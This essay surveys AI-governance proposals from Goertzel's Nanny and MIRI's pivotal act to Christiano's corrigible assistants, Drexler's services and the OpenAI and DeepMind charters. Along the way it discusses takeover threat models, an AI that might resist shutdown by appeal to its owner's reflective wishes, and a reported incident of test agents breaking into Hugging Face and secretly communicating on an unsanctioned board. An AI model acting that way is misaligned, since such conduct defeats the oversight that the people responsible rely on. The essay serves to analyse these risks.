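Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, wanted the first stage to deal directly with everyone else's technology. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel 2011) described a machine perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. He thought that nobody could stop technology from advancing, that small groups would do more and more damage with it, and that Yudkowsky's Friendly AI was far beyond existing science. The Nanny would hold back the dangers while people worked out what kind of superintelligence they wanted.

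The Nanny's goals would include abolishing disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary goods. It would block any technology that threatened this work, and would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary. It would also be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, from quickly becoming more intelligent, and from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. That last rule is closer to a vote than CEV is, because it concerns people as they are rather than as they might become, although the Nanny itself would still judge what the majority would oppose.

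The Nanny would govern, and more heavily than its name suggests. It would then step down in favour of another AI, so people would regain power only if that successor gave it to them. Someone would have to develop the successor during the 200 years, but an unfinished AI smarter than the Nanny is the kind of technology the Nanny is supposed to block. Goertzel did not explain how the Nanny would distinguish its successor from the AIs it should block.

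Goertzel accepted that installing a Nanny would take something like a world government. Either the most powerful countries would have to cooperate far more than they did, or one party would have to go ahead "without asking everybody else's permission", and he thought both were conceivable. Some worried that the developers might secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. He replied that an open, democratic, international project would make this less likely, and that the developers would be afraid to try, since anyone who suspected a secret password might torture them to get it. He answered only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody would notice a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

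According to the encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute objected that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel found a similar objection wholly implausible, because the Nanny would not rewrite itself and so would not have to keep its goals stable through the changes. That removes one hard problem, but a machine that runs the world's robots for two centuries would still have to understand what people mean by "scarcity" and "involuntary", and an error there could do almost as much harm as an error in a sovereign.

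### A tool that helps to design its successor

Holden Karnofsky's tool AI would have no mandate. His 2012 criticism of the Singularity Institute, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces in part, is best known for comparing such an AI to Google Maps, but it also includes a two-stage plan. Karnofsky argued that if people want a Friendly AI, an advanced tool could help them so much that it would make all earlier work on the problem moot. Researchers could propose a set of goals, ask the tool what an agent with those goals would do, and correct the goals before running any agent. The tool could also help improve itself, for a fixed number of rounds.

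Some people had told Karnofsky that teams would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that programmers that reckless would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness either, so security measures were needed to stop them. Safety would then depend on those measures, and he did not say who would run them.

In a long reply that June, Yudkowsky said that a planning tool would need much the same expertise as an agent, because both have to predict the world and work out what their user wants. People would also have to take many of its answers on trust. If the tool printed a DNA sequence and reported that the resulting protein would cure cancer, no human could check how the protein would fold. Asking for plans that people find convincing would create a new problem, because the tool would search for whatever convinces them. One reader gave the example of a patient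 who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool accurately predicts that the patient will die soon, the patient gives up and dies, and the disease is gone at no cost. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay imagined a user asking a tool for peace on earth. The tool tells the user to press Enter, and two years later only crickets are left.

Yudkowsky also disputed that software naturally gives advice. Cars apply stability control without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders without a broker approving each one.

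Gwern went further and argued that agents will tend to outperform tools even at thinking, because they can choose which data to collect and what to compute next. Events have mostly favoured this side of the debate. Companies first sold language models that answered questions, then turned them into agents that carry out long tasks, because customers wanted the tasks done. This suggests that a plan which depends on everybody stopping at tools needs some way to enforce that limit, though it does not show that a tool would have been unsafe.

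### Dewey's four strategies

In *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015), Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the period of danger has to end and not merely become milder. He assumed that every AI project carries some risk of a catastrophic takeoff, so humanity's chance of survival shrinks exponentially as projects follow one another, much as in Yudkowsky's argument about polises. If each project carries a 2% risk, the chance of survival falls to about half after 34 projects, and making projects safer only delays this decline.

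Dewey found four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the risk. They lead to very different governments.

| Strategy | Who ends the risk | Who has the final say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| International coordination | Governments acting together | Those governments |
| Sovereign AI | An AI acting on its own | Probably the AI |
| AI-empowered project | People using an AI they control | Possibly those people |
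| Another decisive technological advantage | Whoever has the technology | Possibly its owners |

Dewey argued that a strategy also has to work even if governments nationalise, regulate or restrict AI projects, and even if many projects are unable or unwilling to take safety precautions. The second condition counts against any plan that consists only of publishing good advice. A sovereign could meet both conditions, but its makers would first have to solve the hardest version of the control problem.

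### The minimal AI and the pivotal act

The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and by 2017 it favoured the AI-empowered project. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future, asking at each point what would most likely have come just before. In the resulting scenario, researchers first steer the field towards AI designs that people can understand. A well-run project with a clear lead then builds an AI with only the abilities it needs. The AI carries out a small set of science and engineering tasks, which yield a technology that ends the acute risk. A stable period follows, in which people improve their judgement and learn to align fully autonomous AIs before choosing a long-run future.

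The builder could be anything from a small start-up to a multinational collaboration, provided it had tight security, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good and enough of a lead to spend time on safety. MIRI did not think any existing project met all its conditions. It was describing what it would expect to have happened if things turned out well, though some readers mistook this for an announcement that MIRI planned to build the AI itself.

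Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a genie that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a limited amount of effort and resources. Making a thousand doses of vaccine would qualify, but keeping humanity healthy would not, because that task has no end. The AI can also ask its user questions before and during the job. Yudkowsky had proposed CEV in 2004 as the program to run first, but Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* puts it last, as something to do with an extremely advanced AI if its makers are extremely confident that they can align it on complicated goals.

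Yudkowsky and his colleagues called the decisive use of a limited AI a pivotal act. The usual example, according to the wiki page *Pivotal act*, is to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that runs most advanced AI, and do nothing else. Yudkowsky meant this only to show, with slight exaggeration, how much power a real plan would need. In another example, a genie scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them 10,000 times faster, so that they do about 190 years of thinking in a week. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be in a race.

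Yudkowsky's circle kept the definition strict to exclude work that is merely useful. An AI confined so tightly that it can only report whether certain mathematical statements have proofs may be very safe, but nobody has found a way to save the world with it. The difficulty with the approach is finding a task big enough to end the danger but narrow enough that an AI built for it is much safer than a sovereign. Delay alone may not be enough, because six extra years help only if somebody has a plan that needs six years or less. Advocates therefore preferred acts that could hold off the danger for as long as necessary.

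### The long reflection

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord described what people might do with the time. He argued that humanity should first reach "existential security", where the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It could then begin a long reflection on what kind of future would be best, and would put off irreversible choices, such as remaking human nature, until it was confident about them. Ord imagined most people getting on with their lives rather than doing philosophy full time, and many might take only a passing interest in the reflection.

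Ord's proposal fits easily with MIRI's stable period, though Ord did not rely on a pivotal act to reach that period. It also avoids one objection to CEV, because real people would do the thinking over generations rather than an AI predicting their conclusions. It does not guarantee that everyone takes part or that the result is wise.

Someone would also have to prevent irreversible choices during the long reflection. If one country wanted to launch a sovereign in year 40, or send self-copying probes to other stars, the rest would need the means to stop it. Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in 2021 for roughly this reason. He thought it would take a strong world government to hold back change for so long, and that such a government might never give up its power. Defenders can answer that the government would need to forbid only a few things, but one of them would be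 dangerous AI, and enforcing that ban could mean inspecting every large data centre.

### Who rules in between

Whoever commands the first AI may already rule, whether or not they plan to build a sovereign later. A genie's owners face temptation every time they give an order, while a sovereign's makers face it mainly during construction, before they have any special power. A project that had just used its AI to melt the world's GPUs could then decide that hostile governments were also a risk.

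The AI's narrowness is a partial defence, because a machine that can only destroy chips cannot collect taxes. But its owners would decide who may own a powerful computer anywhere on Earth, and they could sell exemptions. MIRI tries to address this by requiring trustworthy command, but this condition gives outsiders no way to check who is trustworthy, or to remove them if they change.

The interval might also never end. Britain brought back income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure, and Parliament still renews it every year. Egypt's state of emergency of 1981 lasted until 2012. Goertzel would have answered, much as Yudkowsky did about the Sysop, that love of power is a human trait and a machine built to step down has no reason to stay in power. That is a fair reply about the machine, but the interval could still become permanent, without anybody being corrupt, if the problem that justified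 it stayed unsolved. Goertzel himself suggested that people could launch the Nanny again if nobody knew how to build a good successor after 200 years, and his paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) considers a version designed to prevent a Singularity forever.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley who had worked at MIRI, argued in 2022 that planning a pivotal act does harm before anyone carries it out. If a company builds AI intending to shut down all its rivals by force, the rivals have good reason to distrust it, race it or try to stop it first. Governments might reasonably treat it as a threat. Secrecy would not help much, because staff talk and the company would have to recruit people who were comfortable with the plan. Critch thought a lab with a very capable AI should use it to show outsiders the danger and help them to act, and leave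 any enforcement to a legitimate authority.

Yudkowsky doubted that any authority would act in time. He expected five more groups to become able to destroy the world within about two years of the first. If he was right, a lab that spent those years persuading legislatures might be too late to stop another group from destroying the world. Critch's objection would still apply, because the plan can cause some of the racing that makes the deadline so short. The two men disagreed most about whether a group that could melt every GPU could also convince a government. An AI that can design GPU-melting machines could presumably also produce very good evidence of danger, but politicians might ignore it, as they have ignored good evidence before.

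Some people still prefer a limited AI, even without a pivotal act for it to perform. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* argues that a superintelligence that only wants to follow a human's instructions is more workable than a sovereign with human values, partly because it can help its makers correct it as it becomes smarter. The proposal leaves open who gives the instructions.

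### From a pivotal act to a ban

At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In June 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that the field was not on course to achieve even that.

In 2023 MIRI changed its strategy to put policy first. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people knew far more about how to build it. On Dewey's list, this was a move from the AI-empowered project to international coordination. MIRI had also come to share part of Critch's view, since governments would enforce the halt.

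MIRI changed its position partly because it lost confidence in alignment and partly because it saw "a glimmer of hope" in politics, where policymakers had started to discuss extinction seriously. A group that expects little from governments may back a dangerous plan that does not need them, and drop it when governments seem more willing to listen. But political hope alone would not explain how firmly MIRI now rejects the alternatives. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its own research paper compares four responses to advanced AI. One is a national project that makes the United States dominant, which resembles the powerful, AI-assisted project of 2017 with a government in charge. MIRI's researchers found the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all but one of the four, in which countries build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it for a long halt.

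MIRI evidently no longer expects anyone to build even the minimal AI safely in the time available. It still aims to end the acute danger before anyone makes permanent choices, but through treaties and inspectors instead of such an AI. People would then have to decide whether to build a sovereign. Carlsmith argues in *What is it to solve the alignment problem* that a world that avoids superintelligent agents must either prevent them forever or eventually learn to handle them.

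## Christiano and Drexler: humans govern with AI help

The two-stage plans work only if one AI project is far enough ahead to stop all the others. Paul Christiano did not expect such a project. He had argued in 2014 that new technologies usually spread before their inventors can conquer anyone with them. Over the next few years he developed a picture in which many people and organisations own powerful AIs that work for them, and nobody ever puts an AI in charge. Parliaments still pass laws and companies still compete, but with much better advice and security. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, described a similar world in 2019, though for different reasons.

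### Familiar methods and obedient machines

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. His work starts from what he called the "prosaic" assumption. According to AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?*, this means that developers will build AI with the full range of human abilities by scaling up existing methods, without "any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence".

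If known methods and a great deal of computing power are enough to build superintelligence, as Christiano assumed in 2016, several companies and governments will probably build it at about the same time, and researchers can test safety methods on weaker models first. Whoever finds a secret insight may rule if superintelligence depends on one. Christiano's assumption has held up fairly well, although the transformer, which most leading language models use, did not appear until 2017.

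In 2018 Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that "is trying to do what H wants it to do", where H is its operator. If an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges, the AI is still aligned in this sense, because the definition concerns its motives and not its knowledge. This property, now usually called intent alignment, demands much less than CEV does. The AI has to want to help one person or organisation, which it can ask questions, rather than work out what humanity would want after long reflection.

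Christiano also wanted AIs to be corrigible, or willing to accept correction. Researchers at MIRI had described a corrigible AI as one that lets its programmers change it or switch it off, does not deceive them, reports or repairs a broken off-switch, and ensures that any AIs it builds accept correction too. Together the two ideas describe something like a good civil servant, who may know far more than the minister but keeps the minister informed and accepts a refusal. Voters and courts would still decide who governs, so the programmers would not have to.

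A minister also needs a way to check work too difficult for any human. Christiano's best-known proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, develops this ability in rounds. A finance minister who cannot audit a 4,000-page budget might have forty AIs check a hundred pages each and report what looks wrong. Developers would then train a new AI to reach the same conclusions by itself, and the minister would use forty copies of it on a harder problem. The method works only if small errors do not accumulate from round to round.

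Christiano apparently disliked the idea of a sovereign AI. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's entry on autonomous AI wrote of "sovereign", "I don't think it's a useful or entirely coherent concept". The commenter is almost certainly Christiano, since the comment contains his usual argument against a sudden takeoff and reads like part of one of his many exchanges with Yudkowsky. The commenter argued that an AI free to act on its own preferences might still prefer to follow human directions. The commenter also accepted that a singleton was likely in the very long run, but thought it would have hardly more to do with the first advanced AIs than with present-day people.

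Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied by asking why even a nice AI would not take over the world if it could act without constantly consulting people and needed only 48 hours to get its custom proteins. Their disagreement about the word was largely about speed.

### Copying a rival's strategy

In the future Christiano imagined, some AIs would be misaligned, and he needed a reason why they would not end up controlling everything. He borrowed one from the theory of board games in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019). The second player in noughts and crosses cannot have a sure way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, and an extra move never hurts.

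In Christiano's version, whatever strategy a misaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with the same resources and an aligned AI can use a similar one to gain about as much. This is plausible because very different goals require the same things at first. An AI that wants to cover the galaxy in paperclips needs energy, computers and security, and so do people who haven't yet decided what they want from the galaxy.

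For example, suppose a misaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources, and 99 groups of people, each with an aligned AI, hold 1% each. The misaligned AI designs a better solar factory and becomes ten times richer over a decade. If the 99 groups build similar factories and also become ten times richer, the misaligned AI still holds 1%.

But keeping an AI aligned might make it less productive. If the 99 groups grew by 40% a year while the misaligned AI grew by 50%, the misaligned AI would match all of them combined after about 67 years. Christiano's most important condition is therefore that aligned AI be nearly as productive as misaligned AI, and much of his technical research aimed to achieve this.

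He listed many other ways in which the assumption could fail. People need food and breathable air, so an AI could threaten them with a plague that would not harm it. It might talk them out of their goals when they could not do the same to it. People may also care less about the distant future than an AI does and spend their share sooner. Or they may fail to unite in time against a coup.

An AI may also be more willing to gamble. One critic of the assumption illustrated this with a game between two equally strong sides. Each side in turn can press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both. If neither presses it, each has a 50% chance of winning. The first side values its own victory at 3, the other's victory at 2 and destruction at 0. The second side values its own victory at 3 and every other outcome at 0.

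The second side will press the button if it gets the chance, because 60% of 3 is more than 50% of 3. The first side can foresee this. It can expect 1.2 (60% of 2) if it waits and 1.8 if it presses the button first, but it gets 2 if it surrenders at once, so it surrenders. It could copy its opponent's strategy exactly, but it cares too much about what would be left.

Even where the assumption holds, it protects only the shares people already have. If three companies own all the aligned AI, they can keep it, and a farmer who owns none gains nothing. Christiano's picture depends on ordinary politics to give that farmer a say.

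### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Bostrom's institute, Drexler (2019) argued that superintelligent ability does not have to belong to anything like a mind. He called his alternative "comprehensive AI services". The Alignment Forum's page *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service may draw on more knowledge of languages and the world than any human translator has, but it only turns one text into another.

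Since developing new services is itself a service, the whole collection could eventually do any job, including AI research. Drexler therefore accepted that an intelligence explosion might happen. He expected it to look like an industry speeding up as its research is automated, rather than one program rewriting itself. Somebody could still order an AI agent with broad goals as one more product, but the world would already have superintelligent planning and security services. Drexler thought no agent would be far enough ahead of these to have any of Bostrom's "superpowers".

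Drexler also gave one of the most direct arguments against machine rule. He called it a "surprisingly weak" argument that competition would force countries to cede strategic control to AI. A missile defence system may have to react faster than any person can, but a government can take a month to decide whether to sign a treaty. AIs could prepare excellent options, and people could choose among them at their own pace.

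This distinction between tactics and strategy is useful, but it can fail in the most important cases. If the missile defence system has ninety seconds to decide whether to hit the enemy's launch sites, its tactical decision could start a war. People who choose from a list of options may also have less control than they think, because whoever wrote the list has already limited their choices.

Drexler's remedy for biased advice was to have different AIs criticise one another's proposals. He thought collusion among them would be fragile and easy to disrupt. An incident in July 2026 suggests that collusion can arise without anyone planning it. OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. Drexler could answer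 that he wanted diverse systems with separate tasks, whereas these agents had much in common. But it is cheaper for a company to run 1,200 copies of the best model than to run that many diverse systems.

The industry has only partly followed Drexler's picture. As he expected, many AIs now contribute to AI research. But the same general model often translates, writes code and makes plans, and companies sell it as an agent.

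His world also contains something like Yudkowsky's Sysop. Drexler hoped that strong security services would let humans and software persons live together under "effective yet minimally-restrictive law", and he thought people would want those services to be reliable and unobtrusive. Unlike under the Sysop, people would choose the law and could presumably change it. If the services had arbitrarily large advantages over any threat, as he suggested they could, it would matter a great deal who could give them orders.

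### Whether people can handle the power

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who designed an early digital currency, has been one of Christiano's most persistent critics. Dai worried that human values might fail in unfamiliar conditions, much as image-recognition software does. Aligned AIs could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. The AIs could also offer irresistible pleasures or, while trying to help, produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

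Christiano regarded this as a separate problem from alignment, but did not claim it was less important. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought a well-motivated AI would easily see that it should help people understand their values, and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Dai asked how the AI could tell which actions were high-impact before it knew what people valued. An engineer might consider a reservoir reversible because it could be drained, while the people whose village it flooded would disagree.

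In the comments on the strategy-stealing post, Dai objected that an AI that respects its owner's mistakes will do worse than a misaligned AI with no owner to respect. Christiano replied that the AI should serve what its owner would prefer on reflection, which normally includes staying in control. He compared such an AI to an employee told to make money and ensure that the owner keeps control of that money, rather than one told to start a car company.

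Dai objected that such an AI might resist being switched off if it thought its owner would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano agreed that terms such as "remain in control" and "shut down" had to mean what the owner would take them to mean on reflection. This is reasonable when the owner has pressed the switch by accident, but it also brings back a problem with CEV, in which an AI could ignore a vote because it predicted that the voters would regret it. Strict obedience leaves people in charge but may cause an AI to lose to its rivals. An AI that corrects for people's errors competes better, but it has begun to decide for them.

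### Who gives the orders

An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its operator wants, even if the operator doesn't deserve to be obeyed. Drexler's list of risks includes services that empower bad actors. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), an interview with Malo Bourgon of MIRI, raises the concern that superintelligence would concentrate power in whoever controlled it. Like Alexander's Gardener, a perfectly obedient AI civil service would leave no officials who might refuse a bad order.

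One answer is to build AIs that refuse illegal orders. But in a constitutional crisis, a president and a parliament may each claim that the law is on their side, and an AI that runs the ministries would have to decide between them, as a supreme court would. Its makers could tell it to follow the actual supreme court, but that would not be enough if people also disputed who the judges were.

### Handing over the research

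Christiano's plan already uses AIs to help people supervise other AIs. In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led a new alignment team at OpenAI, went further and proposed building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which would help work out how to align its successors. OpenAI disbanded the team the next year, but the idea survived.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, tested it on ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. Their AI researchers, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, searched the literature, proposed ways to train a fault out of a smaller model, and tested them in runs of about thirty minutes. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the AIs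 from the humans' ideas did not improve the results.

Eight hours is a short time for research, but the larger limitation is that public tests can measure all ten faults. Chen and colleagues chose such faults partly because they can be measured this way. They cite a warning that an automated researcher could be dangerous where people have to judge its work themselves and may miss its errors.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the work AIs could do into running experiments, directly making a particular AI more aligned (for instance by writing its training data), and the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. Present AIs are best suited to the experiments. The political problem lies in the conceptual work, which is much closer to governing. Someone has to decide, for example, whether an AI that drafts a bluff for a diplomat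 is being deceptive. If AIs make thousands of such decisions for their successors, they are writing part of the rules everyone will live under.

Some also doubt that AIs will do this work well. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. In an August 2026 debate with Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of a new alignment organisation, Yudkowsky said he expects the whole problem to be too hard for anything like current human institutions, and Irving strongly disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's position that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction, which would end human rule with the help of superintelligent AI almost as soon as it began.

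### Christiano's warnings of November 2026

Christiano has become much more alarmed. In 2023 he gave a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040, which the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano* called "relatively modest timelines". Back on the programme in November 2026, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slowed down. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, also records him estimating that the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

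He had joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September, but said he was speaking as a private citizen. In public lectures in Toronto a week before the interview appeared, he described a takeover as a situation in which AIs "call the shots" and the American president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. Even if everyone survived, he said, it would be "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

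His account of how an AI might resist a government also shows how strategy-stealing could fail. The AI could recruit human allies and turn people with conflicting goals against one another. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that if the government then tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its powers. The 99 groups in the example could hold 99% of the world's resources and still lose if half of them fought on the wrong side.

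Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He thinks the necessary security would take perhaps six to twelve months to build (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Without that security, a company might slow down for safety while a thief carried on with its methods. He admitted that few people share this view.

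He also thinks that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. Patel summarises the remaining hope as AIs finding the solution during the intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds the world Christiano describes remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016, except in its timing. The dangers may be much the same, but the timing matters a great deal to the remedy, because people cannot spend years learning to supervise each generation of AI if the next one arrives within weeks.

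### How long people could stay in charge

Christiano did not always present human rule as permanent. In a 2018 interview, he discussed how people might gradually hand decisions over to AIs, using the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator for reasons no physicist can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or they can refuse and give up everything they do not understand. Accelerators are a fairly easy case because a bad one fails visibly, while a bad pension reform might take forty years to fail.

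How long a country could insist on human decisions depends on how quickly it falls behind its rivals as a result. If it falls 5% further behind each year, its relative size halves in about 14 years. At 0.1% a year, halving takes nearly 700 years. Drexler's argument about tactics and strategy implies a low rate, and Dai's argument about owners' mistakes implies a higher one. A treaty could make the rate matter less by imposing the same delay on everyone.

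Some researchers no longer count on human control lasting. David Dalrymple, who used to work on AI systems with mathematically proven safety limits, now considers worldwide coordination implausible. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he puts his hope in AIs that recognise shared ideas of the good and form coalitions to defend them. That gives AIs a role much closer to Yudkowsky's Friendly AI than to Christiano's assistants. Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil have also debated what to do next. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), one of their main disagreements was how well AIs would treat people they vastly outnumber and outthink, a question that matters much less if people can still reliably say no to AIs.

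Christiano's picture has an advantage over the sovereign even if it ends in AI rule, because people could hand over one kind of decision at a time, see what happened, take some of them back, and vote on each step. But corrigible AI does not ensure that they do any of this. In the imaginary flood-defence republic, the ministers would have stopped reading what they signed even if the AI that came to run it had been perfectly obedient.

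## Missions of DeepMind, OpenAI and their later rivals

Demis Hassabis first showed the name DeepMind publicly in August 2010, on a slide at the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute. Hodson recounts in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the event. Thiel later supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Most earlier accounts of machine rule came from people who had no means of building the machine, whereas Hassabis had to describe one to an investor, who might not need to be told who would be in charge of it.

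### DeepMind's plan to solve everything else

DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do intellectual work at least as well as a person. Hassabis told the *Observer* that he expected AGI to master macroeconomics and financial systems, along with cancer and climate change. Nearly everyone wants a cure for cancer, but people disagree about whether a government should accept higher unemployment to bring down inflation. Even a perfect economist could only tell them what each choice would lead to, and an AI that also made the choice would be governing.

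While still at school, Hassabis told Mustafa Suleyman, later a co-founder of DeepMind, that the world needed grand simulations to solve its toughest social problems. He tried to build one as a video game, *Republic: The Revolution*, but it proved too hard to program and his studio released a simpler version. Dubarle had imagined a similar machine in 1948 and worried about the state that would own it.

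Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement", which would put any core AGI technology that DeepMind created under the control of an Ethics Board. The board's membership was secret, but another source said it included all three DeepMind founders. If these anonymous sources were right, a private contract settled who would control an AGI that DeepMind built, without involving voters or governments.

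DeepMind also tried independent oversight on a smaller scale. Its health division, which Suleyman led, had an Independent Review Panel of people from British health care and technology. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was mostly for show. According to Hodson's sources, Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, answered that members could criticise DeepMind in public, which directors usually can't. But the panel had no say over who owned the division. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health work, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice.

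The larger arrangement was little more successful. In 2021 The Verge reported that a different board, "staffed mostly by senior Google executives", would oversee DeepMind's future work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told staff that the merger would speed up progress towards a world in which AI helps to solve humanity's biggest challenges. DeepMind had kept its aim but was no longer a separate company. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* reports that Google has since agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons, although Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like this would happen.

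In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) describes staff in London wondering whether power was moving to Google's headquarters in California. It is not publicly known whether the Ethics Board still has any rights over AGI.

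### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI began as an answer to DeepMind. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection that draws on court filings. Altman suggested a Manhattan Project for AI whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Musk was more worried about DeepMind. He wrote in 2016 that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" (quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*). DeepMind's mission doesn't mention ruling the world, but a single program that solves everything would be well placed to do it.

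By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that building AGI would cost billions of dollars, and they began to negotiate over turning the non-profit into a company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half of the company. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 people, or perhaps 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". His influence would then fall to 25%. Each member would need good morals and some understanding of AI. The existing directors would choose most of the new members, and Musk did not suggest a seat for any government or for anyone elected by the public.

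Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of the other founders, replied on 20 September. They told Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, but said that Musk's own terms would let him become a dictator too. They admitted that they had given little thought to what success would mean, because it had seemed hubristic. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive, and asked how AGI was connected to his political goals. Musk answered nine minutes later that this was "the final straw".

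OpenAI (2024) published this exchange while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, so it had an obvious reason to choose emails that made him look bad. The doubts about Altman make the exchange more believable, since they hardly help the company he now runs. Sutskever and Brockman feared a person with an obedient AI, much like the owner of Bostrom's genie. Their email does not mention an AI that rules in its own right.

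Two months earlier, Brockman had sketched a longer plan in three stages. OpenAI would be a research non-profit until the end of 2017, a company from 2018, and then a "government project" from a date he wrote as two question marks. He did not say which government he meant or what it would do with the AI.

### The charter of 2018

OpenAI's 2018 charter restated the founders' worries in more formal language. It says OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which would presumably include most civil service work.

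The first set of promises in OpenAI's charter concerns who benefits. OpenAI undertakes to use "any influence we obtain" over AGI for the good of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The word "unduly" leaves room for some concentration, and OpenAI would judge how much. OpenAI also accepts a primary fiduciary duty to humanity, which means it must put humanity's interests before anyone else's. Under the charter, humanity benefits from this duty but doesn't direct OpenAI, much as a child doesn't direct a guardian.

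Under the heading of long-term safety, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This is a direct remedy for a race, and few companies have ever promised anything like it. But OpenAI decides whether the other project is safe enough and close enough. Suppose two rivals have both adopted the clause, and each has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Read literally, the clause might oblige each to help the other, but more likely each would decide that it was slightly ahead and keep competing.

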